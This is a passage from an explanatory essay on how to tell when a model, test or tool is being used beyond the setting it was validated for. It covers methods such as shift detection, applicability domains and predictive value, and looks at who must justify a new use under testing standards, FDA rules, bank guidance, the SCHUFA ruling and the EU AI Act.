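*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further, arguing that the ranking of models looks stable because the usual tests leave out the changes that would upset it, namely those that turn a helpful shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, into a harmful one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the ranking. ImageNot's labels are noisy too, but its models were trained and tested on the same kind of images, so they never faced such a change.

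### What the successes have in common

When these transfers worked, people reused only part of what the tool had provided in its original setting and got the rest from the new setting.

| What people carried over | What they needed from the new setting | What had to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | A mapping to the new subject | The assumptions behind the equations |
| Effects within age groups | Each group's share of the population | How each group responds |
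| The order of patients by risk | Outcomes for some local patients | Which patients are at higher risk |
| The order of image classifiers | The chosen model's accuracy on local images | Which models do better |

The last column is the hardest to check. A full trial in New York would show whether New Yorkers respond as people in Los Angeles do, but it would also make the Los Angeles trial unnecessary. A smaller study can test the assumption that matters most. Because 80% of New Yorkers in the example are old, a one-point error in the effect on older people shifts the estimated average for the city by 0.8 points, while the same error for younger people shifts it by only 0.2. If researchers can afford only one small trial in New York, they should run it on older people.

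## How can one tell that a tool is outside its scope?

A small trial on older New Yorkers is a good test once somebody suspects that age matters. But people who reuse a tool often know only that it worked somewhere else and that the new setting is different, and don't know which differences matter. Several methods can help, though each detects only some kinds of problem.

### Listing the differences

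The cheapest method needs no new data. It compares the tested use with the proposed one under Parker's five headings of target, user, method, circumstances and goal, and asks what evidence covers each difference. Suppose nurses at a pain clinic use a questionnaire to find patients with severe depression, and an employer wants to send it to all its staff. (The questionnaire is invented, and so are its results below.)

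| | Clinic (tested) | Employer (proposed) | Evidence about the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Patients in chronic pain | Office staff | None |
| User | A nurse | A personnel officer | None |
| Method | Questions in person | Online form | One study found similar scores either way |
| Circumstances | Answers are confidential | The employer sees the answers | None |
| Goal | Choose whom a psychiatrist should interview | The same | Not needed |

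Three of the four changes have no evidence behind them. The table doesn't show how much each change matters, so somebody has to judge that. The most worrying change is probably that the employer sees the answers, because depressed staff may hide their symptoms. A table like this also leaves out any difference that nobody thought of.

Engineers who model the human body have formalized this comparison, since they often can't test a prediction inside a living patient. *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* breaks the question of whether old evidence applies to a new use into steps. Engineers who follow V&V 40, a standard for medical devices, also consider how much depends on the model. According to *In silico trials*, they begin with the question they want to answer and the model's role in answering it, then assess the risk, which determines how much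 evidence they need.

*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies the standard to a simulation of the metal plates that surgeons use on broken ribs. The manufacturer might approve a modified plate using the simulation alone, or might also test new plates physically and rely mainly on those tests. Other things being equal, the simulation needs stronger evidence when it is used alone, because no physical test would reveal its errors.

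### Do the new inputs look like the old ones?

If data from both settings are available, a program can find differences that people would miss. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) sorts current methods into three families. Some measure the distance between two datasets, some test statistically whether both come from the same distribution, and some train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart.

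*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes training a classifier to tell old data from new, using half of each, then testing it on the other halves. If the old and new data are alike, the classifier can only guess, and will be right about half the time. Suppose the employer tests such a classifier on 100 questionnaires from patients and 100 from staff, and it identifies the source of 120 of the 200 correctly. Guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time, so the two groups' answers differ.

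Rabanser and colleagues compared several methods for detecting changes in data, using small images that they had altered, for example by adding noise. The best method compared the existing model's outputs on old and new data rather than the raw inputs. But a classifier trained to distinguish old data from new helped show what had changed. It can pick out the new examples that least resemble the old ones for an expert to label. If the existing model gets many of them wrong, the change is probably harmful.

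The labels are necessary because a difference in inputs may be harmless. ImageNot's pictures were easy to tell from ImageNet's, yet the same model designs did best on both. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022) makes the same point about programs that analyse how the parts of a text relate, and adds that an imperceptible change in the inputs can matter greatly if the correct answers have changed.

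*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives the usual names for these changes. *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs while their relationship to the outcome stays the same, *concept drift* is a change in that relationship, and *label shift* is a change in how common each outcome is. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that checks on inputs give no signal of pure concept drift, in which the inputs stay the same. For example, a lender's applicants may report the same incomes, debts and jobs as last year's, but many more of them will default if the town's main factory is about to close.

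### The applicability domain of a toxicity model

Toxicologists have a version of the input check for QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) models, which predict a chemical's effects from its structure. A model's *applicability domain* is the range of chemicals for which its predictions should be reliable.

Hou, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption*, modelled how strongly chemicals bind to transthyretin, a protein that carries thyroid hormone in the blood. They described each chemical by 25 numbers, or descriptors, such as how readily it dissolves in fat. To see whether a new chemical is in the domain, they calculated its *leverage*:

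h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x holds the new chemical's descriptors and X holds those of all the training chemicals. Leverage measures how far the chemical is from the centre of the training data, taking into account how much each descriptor varies and which ones tend to vary together. A chemical is outside the domain if its leverage is above

h\* = 3(p + 1)/n

where p is the number of descriptors and n the number of training chemicals. With 25 descriptors and 1,001 chemicals, the threshold is 78/1,001, or about 0.08.

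Suppose a model has one descriptor and 100 training chemicals, and the descriptor is scaled so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A chemical with descriptor value x then has a leverage of x²/100. The threshold is 0.06, so a chemical is outside the model's scope if it is more than about 2.4 standard deviations from the average.

Leverage can't detect a gap in the middle of the data. If half of those 100 chemicals have a value of −1 and half have +1, a new chemical at 0 has a leverage of zero, the lowest possible, although no training chemical resembles it.

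In the transthyretin study, 97.5% of the test chemicals and 96.0% of the validation chemicals were in the model's domain. Hou and colleagues warn that these shares are high mainly because all the chemicals came from the same collection. Within the domain, the model was least accurate for strong binders, which a regulator most wants to find. On a binding scale that runs roughly from 0 to 100, the average error on the test chemicals was about 15 points for those below 30 and 26 points for those above 70.

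Many developers skip the domain check. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found that 32 of the thyroid disruption models it examined, about 37%, had no explicit applicability domain. It also notes that there is no single accepted way to define one.

### When only the purpose has changed

Hou and colleagues intended their model to rank chemicals for further testing. Suppose a regulator instead uses the same predictions for the same chemicals to declare the weak binders safe for the thyroid. Because the inputs are identical, a classifier trained to distinguish the old inputs from the new would do no better than guessing, and every chemical would have the same leverage as before. Both checks would pass even though the predictions do not support the new use. A chemical can disrupt the thyroid without binding to transthyretin, for instance by blocking hormone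 production, and Hou and colleagues say that binding alone does not predict thyroid disruption.

The algorithm that chose patients for extra care would also have passed, because predicting cost and judging need involve the same patients and records.

Chemical regulators have a separate check for whether a prediction suits its intended use. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) sets four requirements for a prediction: the input is correct, the chemical is in the model's domain, the prediction is reliable, and the result is fit for the regulatory purpose. A prediction can meet the first three and fail the last. For example, a model may reliably predict how fast a chemical turns into something else when the regulator needs to know how fast it breaks down completely.

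A prediction can also be too imprecise for a particular decision. If a rule depends on whether a chemical's solubility is above 0.10 mg per litre, a highly uncertain prediction of 0.09 doesn't establish which side of the threshold the chemical is on, though it might be good enough for a rough ranking. The OECD therefore tells assessors to reassess a model for each new purpose.

### Checking predictions against outcomes

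The most direct test is to check whether the tool gives the right answers in the new setting. Suppose the depression questionnaire flags 80% of people with severe depression (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90% of people without it (its *specificity*). Severe depression affects 20% of the clinic's patients and 2% of the employer's staff.

| Out of 1,000 people | Clinic | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Severely depressed | 200 | 20 |
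| Correctly flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Missed | 40 | 4 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flagged people who are depressed | 67% | 14% |

The last row is the *positive predictive value*. Its formula is

sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* points out that negative results become more trustworthy as a condition gets rarer. About 5% of the patients whom the questionnaire clears are depressed, compared with less than 0.5% of the staff.

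Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the employer does with the result. Wrongly flagging six people for each one correctly flagged may be acceptable if flagged staff are offered a confidential talk with a psychiatrist, but not if they are suspended from work. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, which draws on tuberculosis testing, accordingly recommends that testing policies take each setting's disease and population into account.

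The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, which is only roughly true. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Validation Studies on a Diabetes Case Definition* combined six tests of a rule for identifying people with diabetes from administrative health records. The pooled sensitivity was 82%, but the true sensitivity in a future study could plausibly be from under 50% to over 90%. Sensitivity was 74% to 76% in studies that compared the rule with surveys, and 84% to 92% in those that compared it with medical records. If the depression questionnaire's sensitivity fell to 50% among staff, only 9% of the people it flagged would be depressed.

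Average results can also hide a failure in one group. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10% for both day workers and night workers. If 81 of 900 day workers (9%) and 19 of 100 night workers (19%) fall ill, the combined rate is 10%. The model therefore looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it understates the night workers' risk by almost half.

Discrimination needs the same check, because a model can have a high overall AUC but be worse at ranking the patients who matter most, as Epic's second sepsis model was.

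Checking each group takes a lot of data. If the questionnaire flags 16 of 20 depressed staff, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take about 250 depressed people, which means about 12,500 staff if 2% are depressed. Checking men and women separately with the same precision would take twice as many staff if depression were equally common in both. A small study that finds no significant difference between groups is therefore weak evidence that the groups don't differ.

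### Does a score mean the same thing in every group?

Scores can also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the construct. Suppose one of the questionnaire's ten questions asks about crying. Men may report less crying than women who are just as depressed. To check, researchers can compare men and women with the same score on the other nine questions. If 60% of these women and 30% of these men say that they cried last week, a difference in depression is unlikely to explain the gap. The question has *differential item functioning*, meaning that people with the same level of the construct answer it differently depending on their group.

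*Measurement invariance* is the broader requirement that scores relate to the construct in the same way in every group. For one question, a simple model is

answer = a + b × depression + error

If a differs between groups, equally depressed people will give different answers on average. If b differs, the same improvement in depression will change the answers by different amounts. The groups' average scores are comparable only if both a and b are the same. BMI fails this test because the same BMI corresponds to different amounts of body fat in different ethnic groups.

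Matching people on the other questions can't reveal a bias that affects every question equally. If staff understate all their symptoms because their employer sees the answers, their scores will look like those of less depressed people. Detecting this bias requires an independent measure, such as interviews with a psychiatrist.

Machine-learning models raise a related problem when people use them as measuring instruments. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two models to work out the temperature from other sensor readings. The models used different but overlapping sets of sensors. When tested on a later period, they had similar errors, were about equally well calibrated and coped about equally well with added noise. Yet the difference between their readings varied systematically with the true temperature. An invented example shows how this can happen:

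| True temperature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 2°C | −2°C |
| 15°C | 15°C | 15°C |
| 30°C | 28°C | 32°C |

The models' errors are equally large, so a standard accuracy test would give both models the same score. But someone studying how much the temperature varies would get a range of 26 degrees from model A and 34 from model B.

Žliobaitė calls a measurement *stable* if all the models that a training procedure could legitimately have produced give about the same reading for the same observation. Testing for this requires at least two models, as does comparing benchmarks. The experiment used one dataset and two simple models, so it shows that equally accurate models can disagree in this way, but it doesn't show how often they do. When the true temperature is known, plotting a model's errors against it would reveal the problem without a second model.

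Comparing models is more useful when there is no true value to check against. If two toxicity classifiers give systematically different scores, at least one is measuring toxicity badly or measuring something else. Agreement doesn't show that both are right, since they may have learned the same mistakes from the same labels.

### Tracing a claim to its evidence

Sometimes reading the existing evidence is enough. One can trace a claim about what a tool can do through its citations to an actual measurement, then note whom the study covered and what it tested. Any current use outside what was covered and tested has no known support. Watkins and Chen traced the four-fifths rule this way.

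*All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?* (Corlay, Pelcat and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from life cycle assessment (LCA), which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. Popular figures put the carbon footprint of an email at 4 to 50 grams of CO₂. These figures included a share of the energy that devices and networks use anyway, so they don't show how much carbon someone saves by not sending an email, which is usually far less. In 2020 the writer Mike Berners-Lee said that the British government appeared to have misused a press release from the energy company OVO, which had used estimates from the 2010 edition of his book.

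Corlay and colleagues want every model to come with a list of the models and measurements it depends on and the conditions in which it is valid. Otherwise, they warn, a weak model can gain credibility by being built into a respected one, which they call "model washing". Some of them had trouble tracing their own results when an update to Ecologits, a calculator of AI's environmental footprint, significantly changed the figures they were presenting and the earlier version was no longer available.

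Tracing finds uses that no study supports, but such a use may still work, and a company may have tested it without publishing the result. A citation can also lead to a study that is wrong. Corlay and colleagues mention Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's finding that economic growth falls sharply when public debt exceeds 90% of GDP. Anyone could trace that claim to its source, but finding the errors in the spreadsheet required redoing the calculations.

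### When the outcomes are missing

It is hardest to tell that a tool is outside its scope when nobody can see whether it was right, and sometimes the tool itself causes this. Suppose psychiatrists interview only the staff whom the questionnaire flags. They will find the 16 depressed people among the 114 it flagged, but not the 4 among the 886 it cleared. If two of those four later seek help, the records will show 18 depressed people, 16 of them flagged, and a sensitivity of 89% instead of 80%. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased when reporting the results* models this error for screening trials in which missed cases are counted as healthy people. In its example, the observed sensitivity of a single test was 14% too high, which would make a true 80% look like 91%.

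A tool can also change the outcome it predicts. If a correct warning leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the warning looks like a false alarm. A hospital can avoid this by running a new model for a while with its scores hidden, so that nobody acts on them.

Even without the missing outcomes, one can work out how large the error could be. From the interviews alone, the questionnaire's sensitivity could be anything from 2% (if everyone it cleared is depressed) to 100% (if none of them are). Interviewing a random sample of the people it cleared narrows this range. If psychiatrists interview 100 of them and find nobody depressed, the share of depressed people among all those cleared is very likely below 3%, which means at most about 27 missed cases and a sensitivity of at least 38%.

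If there are no outcome data, any limit on the error has to come from assumptions. Suppose the employer has no interview results but knows from national surveys that between 2% and 5% of such staff are severely depressed. If the clinic's sensitivity and specificity still hold, between 14% and 30% of flagged staff are depressed. The employer can ask whether its plan would be acceptable even at 14%.

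In an early systematic attempt from engineering, Falkenhainer's *Modeling without amnesia* proposed using a model's past errors to put an upper limit on its error in a new case, before anyone runs it. In one example, a simple model treats a lever that opens a valve as perfectly rigid, although a real lever bends. Suppose an engineer has measured the resulting error as 5% with the lever at position 0.15 and now wants to use the model at position 0.12. The lever bends less when it is turned less, so the error should be no more than 5%. If that is tolerable, the engineer can use the simple model without another test.

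The method requires knowing only whether each change makes the error larger or smaller. It can also apply to a different system made of similar parts. If ignoring the friction from four bends in a pipe causes a tolerable error, ignoring the friction from two bends will too, provided the flow is no faster.

Changes with opposite effects are harder to judge. If the new lever is also 10% longer, the extra length increases the bending by about a third and the smaller turn reduces it by a fifth, for a net increase of about 6%. The old measurement is then no longer an upper limit on the error. Falkenhainer could work this out because mechanics has a formula for how levers bend. Nobody has a comparable formula for how the questionnaire's errors change when an employer sees the answers, so the clinic's error rates are not an upper limit on the employer's.

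### In what order should one apply the checks?

The OECD puts fitness for purpose last of its four requirements for a prediction, while V&V 40 starts with the question the model is meant to help answer. Starting with the purpose usually saves work, because checking the inputs can't make a tool suitable if it addresses the wrong question. Checks that take little effort should also come before those that take more.

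1. State the new purpose and what depends on the answer, then list how the new use differs from the tested one.
2. Trace the existing evidence and see which of the differences it covers. If nothing connects the tool's output to the new purpose, stop here or choose a less demanding use.
3. Compare the old and new inputs. A large difference shows where to look for errors, but finding no difference is not a pass.
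4. If the tool will compare groups, check that its scores mean the same thing in each.
5. Test the tool against outcomes in the new setting, group by group, and before anyone acts on its output if possible.
6. If outcomes are missing, check a random sample of the cases the tool passed over. If even that is impossible, work out the worst plausible error and use the tool only if that error would be acceptable.

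Good results at step 5 outweigh a bad result at step 3. If interviews with a random sample of staff show that the questionnaire finds most of the depressed people among them, the employer has the evidence missing from the table, even if the staff's answers look nothing like the patients'.

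## Who has to justify a new use?

Somebody has to pay for those interviews. The employer wants the new use, but the company that sells the questionnaire knows it better and earns money from every copy.

Under the American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the employer would have to supply the evidence. Three professional bodies for educational research, psychology and measurement publish the *Standards* together, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. Standard 1.4 of the 1999 edition, which the California State Personnel Board reproduces in a manual on selecting staff, makes it "incumbent on the user to justify the new use". The current edition, from 2014, keeps the rule. Test developers should also state what the scores are meant to show and for whom, and warn users about likely interpretations that nobody has investigated.

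The psychologist Lee Cronbach chaired the committee that wrote the first version in 1954. He later recalled that the committee had rejected a proposal to give good tests a seal of approval, because any test has many possible uses and a seal could not separate the sound uses from the unsound ones. The committee also wanted people to try tests in new ways.

This puts the burden on the person who knows the new use and benefits from it, but that person may be unable to meet it. A precise test of the depression questionnaire needs responses from thousands of staff, so an employer with 300 can't run one alone. It would have to pool results with other employers or find a less demanding use.

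The *Standards* are professional guidance, although court cases often cite them, according to *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards*. Test developers follow them unevenly. When Gregory Cizek and colleagues looked at 283 published tests in 2008, very few came with evidence about the consequences of testing or about how people arrive at their answers. So the evidence is often incomplete even for the uses developers intended. Nobody reviews employers who quietly start using an old test for a new purpose.

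### Doctors and banks

American law ties a medical device's authorisation to its intended use. The manufacturer has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about that use and may not promote the device for other uses. The FDA can infer the intended use from the label and from the manufacturer's advertising and conduct, but not solely from the manufacturer's knowledge that doctors use the device in other ways.

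Doctors may depart from the label when they treat a patient. If a program is authorised to detect strokes in adults, a doctor may run it on a 15-year-old without first proving to the FDA that it works in teenagers. The doctor answers for the choice afterwards, under malpractice law and professional standards. The rule is lenient because some patients have no authorised alternative.

The best-known figures on how doctors use this freedom are for drugs, which have a similar rule. David Radley and colleagues estimated that 21% of the uses of common drugs by American office-based doctors in 2001 were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. About 15% of all uses were therefore both off-label and poorly supported. Some of these uses may have worked well, but no one was required to test whether they did.

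Banking supervisors recently loosened their approach to *model risk*, the risk of losses from relying on models. Their 2011 guidance told banks to validate each model against its design objectives and business uses. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which warns that even a sound model can be risky if a bank misapplies it. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, "sound practice involves considering additional analysis" of the new use and its limits. A bank that wants to use its mortgage-default model for small-business loans should therefore at least consider checking it on small businesses.

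The supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act when poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, though KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the supervisors plan to ask for information about both. They withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

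"Effective challenge" may be the part of the guidance most useful for preventing overextension. It means that a model's reviewers should have the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. Many of the bank modellers who distrusted the Gaussian copula had the expertise but evidently lacked the standing.

Guidance of this kind doesn't guarantee good reviews. In January 2012, nine months after the first version came out, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new risk model for one of its trading portfolios, and the measured risk fell by about half. The portfolio later lost about $6 billion. The bank's own investigation found spreadsheet errors in the model and an inadequate review before approval. One bank's failure can't show whether others improved, and the 2026 version is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

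### Do people read the label?

In AI, developers often state a model's intended use in a *model card*, a short document that accompanies the model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A card should name the main intended uses and users, list uses that are out of scope, and report the model's performance, by group where that matters. This resembles the developer's responsibilities under the testing standards, but nothing obliges a model's users to take on the responsibilities those standards give to test users.

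Many model cards are incomplete. A 2024 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. The sections they most often left out included those on limitations and evaluation, which someone considering a new use needs most. Commercial documentation can also be incomplete. In 2022 Jonathan Lu and colleagues checked Epic's documents for 12 of its clinical models against 15 sets of reporting guidelines, and a typical document covered less than half of the recommended items.

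It is less clear whether users follow the model cards. Liang's team added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and weekly downloads tended to rise. People seem to like documented models, but we can't tell from download counts whether they kept to the intended uses.

At least one prominent model card had little effect. OpenAI's 2021 card for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, listed every deployed use, commercial or not, as out of scope. The following year, the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion built part of CLIP into it, and companies sold products that ran on it. CLIP's licence allowed this. The developers also had some evidence of how well it worked, since they could look at the pictures, so this wasn't clearly a case of overextension.

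### The SCHUFA case

European data-protection law has a different test, based on how much weight people give a score. The test comes from a dispute over SCHUFA, a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data-protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the European Union's highest court.

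The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Anyone who makes such a decision must give meaningful information about the logic involved.

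The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) reports a gap described by the Wiesbaden court. If the lender alone had made a decision, OQ could not have found out from anyone how her score worked. SCHUFA knew but would not have owed her an explanation, and the lender could not have explained a formula it had never seen.

The Court of Justice closed the gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with someone. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that the Court relied on the finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), adds that the GDPR prohibits such scoring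 in principle. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, which they seriously doubted.

Suppose two banks buy the same score. The first refuses everyone below 90 without further checks. The second reads each applicant's bank statements and lends to half of those below 90. Producing the score counts as a decision for the first bank's applicants and probably not for the second's, though the number, formula and small print are identical. SCHUFA couldn't avoid responsibility by describing its score as only information. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin court relied on written warnings and on the judge's assurance that the score had carried little weight.

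Authority in this sense is hard to measure. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 people with low scores. If loan officers who never saw the score would have refused 90 of the 100 anyway, the score changed five decisions. If they would have refused 40, it changed 55. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so a better test would compare similar applicants just above and just below the cut-off. An article on the legal site Mondaq, *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice.

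The ruling determines who is responsible for a score, but doesn't require anyone to show that the score works. If a bank relies on a score, it counts as a decision whether it is accurate or useless. The bank also used OQ's score for the purpose SCHUFA had intended. The reasoning would be more relevant to overextension if a landlord relied on the same score to choose tenants. SCHUFA could then be making automated decisions about housing, even if it hadn't built the score for that purpose.

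In 2025 SCHUFA announced a simpler score based on 12 criteria that consumers can look up. The case may have encouraged this change.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on the *provider* of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, and fewer on a *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, and has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original provider must then help by sharing technical documentation and known failures and by giving access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

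None of this applies yet, so any claim that Article 25 makes deployers more careful is a prediction. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's timeline for the *AI Act*. As of December 2026, the Act's bans on certain practices and its duties for makers of general-purpose models do apply.

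*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives examples where the line is clear and where it isn't. In the first three, a retailer has bought a system that passed an assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs.

| What the company does | Does it become the provider? |
|---|---|
| Uses the ranking system for internal promotions as well, with new staff data and video analysis | Probably |
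| Uses it for all advertised jobs, not only entry-level ones | Unclear |
| Changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear |
| Builds a tool on a general-purpose system to rank applicants by their CVs | Yes |
| Gives all staff a general-purpose assistant, which some in personnel use to compare candidates | Unclear |

The original assessment matters a great deal to the retailer because changes the vendor foresaw in it don't count as substantial modifications. The vendor can therefore influence who pays for later checks by defining the original purpose broadly or narrowly. A broad definition helps the retailer only if the vendor tested the system for all the uses it covers.

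Checking each system separately can also miss a problem. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another, on the ward, uses that rating to set its alarm threshold. The first program's vendor recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward program now receives ratings unlike those in its tests, and may miss patients it would have caught before. Nobody has changed the ward program, and the vendor had declared the update to the first program in advance, so neither has clearly undergone a substantial modification.

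### General-purpose models

A general-purpose system isn't assessed for a particular purpose, so there is no assessed use to compare a new one with. Its maker can't list every use and often can't see how customers use it.

A blanket disclaimer may not be enough to protect the maker. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that a system marketed as broadly applicable, without consistent limits, should count as intended for high-risk uses too. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the maker's examples or advertising promoted them. The SCHUFA ruling also went beyond the maker's label, but it relied on how much weight clients gave the system rather than how the maker presented it. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind courts.

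Changing a system's purpose may also require no technical work. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that significantly modifies a general-purpose model becomes the modified model's provider. One indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The company that built the recruiting tool used no training compute, because it only wrote instructions for an existing system. It would not meet that test, but the rule on intended purpose still applies to it.

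People disagree about who should carry most of the burden. During the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of very large models, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the technology. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and one of his objections was that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. The AI Now Institute and a group of experts had taken the other side in 2023, urging the EU to regulate general-purpose AI and not let developers avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

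Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in where the threshold is set, supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appears, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions. The worry is still reasonable, because a university whose lecturers draft exam questions with a chatbot is poorly placed to assess the model behind it.

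It seems better to assign testing to whoever can find a fault most easily than to whoever is nominally in charge. Suppose 500 companies use one model to rank CVs, and it marks down foreign degrees. If each company has to discover this alone, many will repeat the same test, and the smaller ones probably won't run it at all. The developer could test for it once. But if one company's job description makes the model favour people who have worked night shifts, only that company is likely to notice. The developer should therefore test for faults that many customers would share and publish the results, while each deployer checks its own use. Article 25's duty to share known failures fits this division, but the exemption for developers who forbid high-risk uses works against it, because a deployer who ignores the ban still needs the information.

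Both sides assume that somebody chooses the new use. Schnurr points out that an AI agent may take on a high-risk task without anyone deciding that it should. If a manager tells an AI office assistant to fill a vacancy, and it ranks the candidates as one step, Article 25 doesn't make clear who has to show that it ranks them well.
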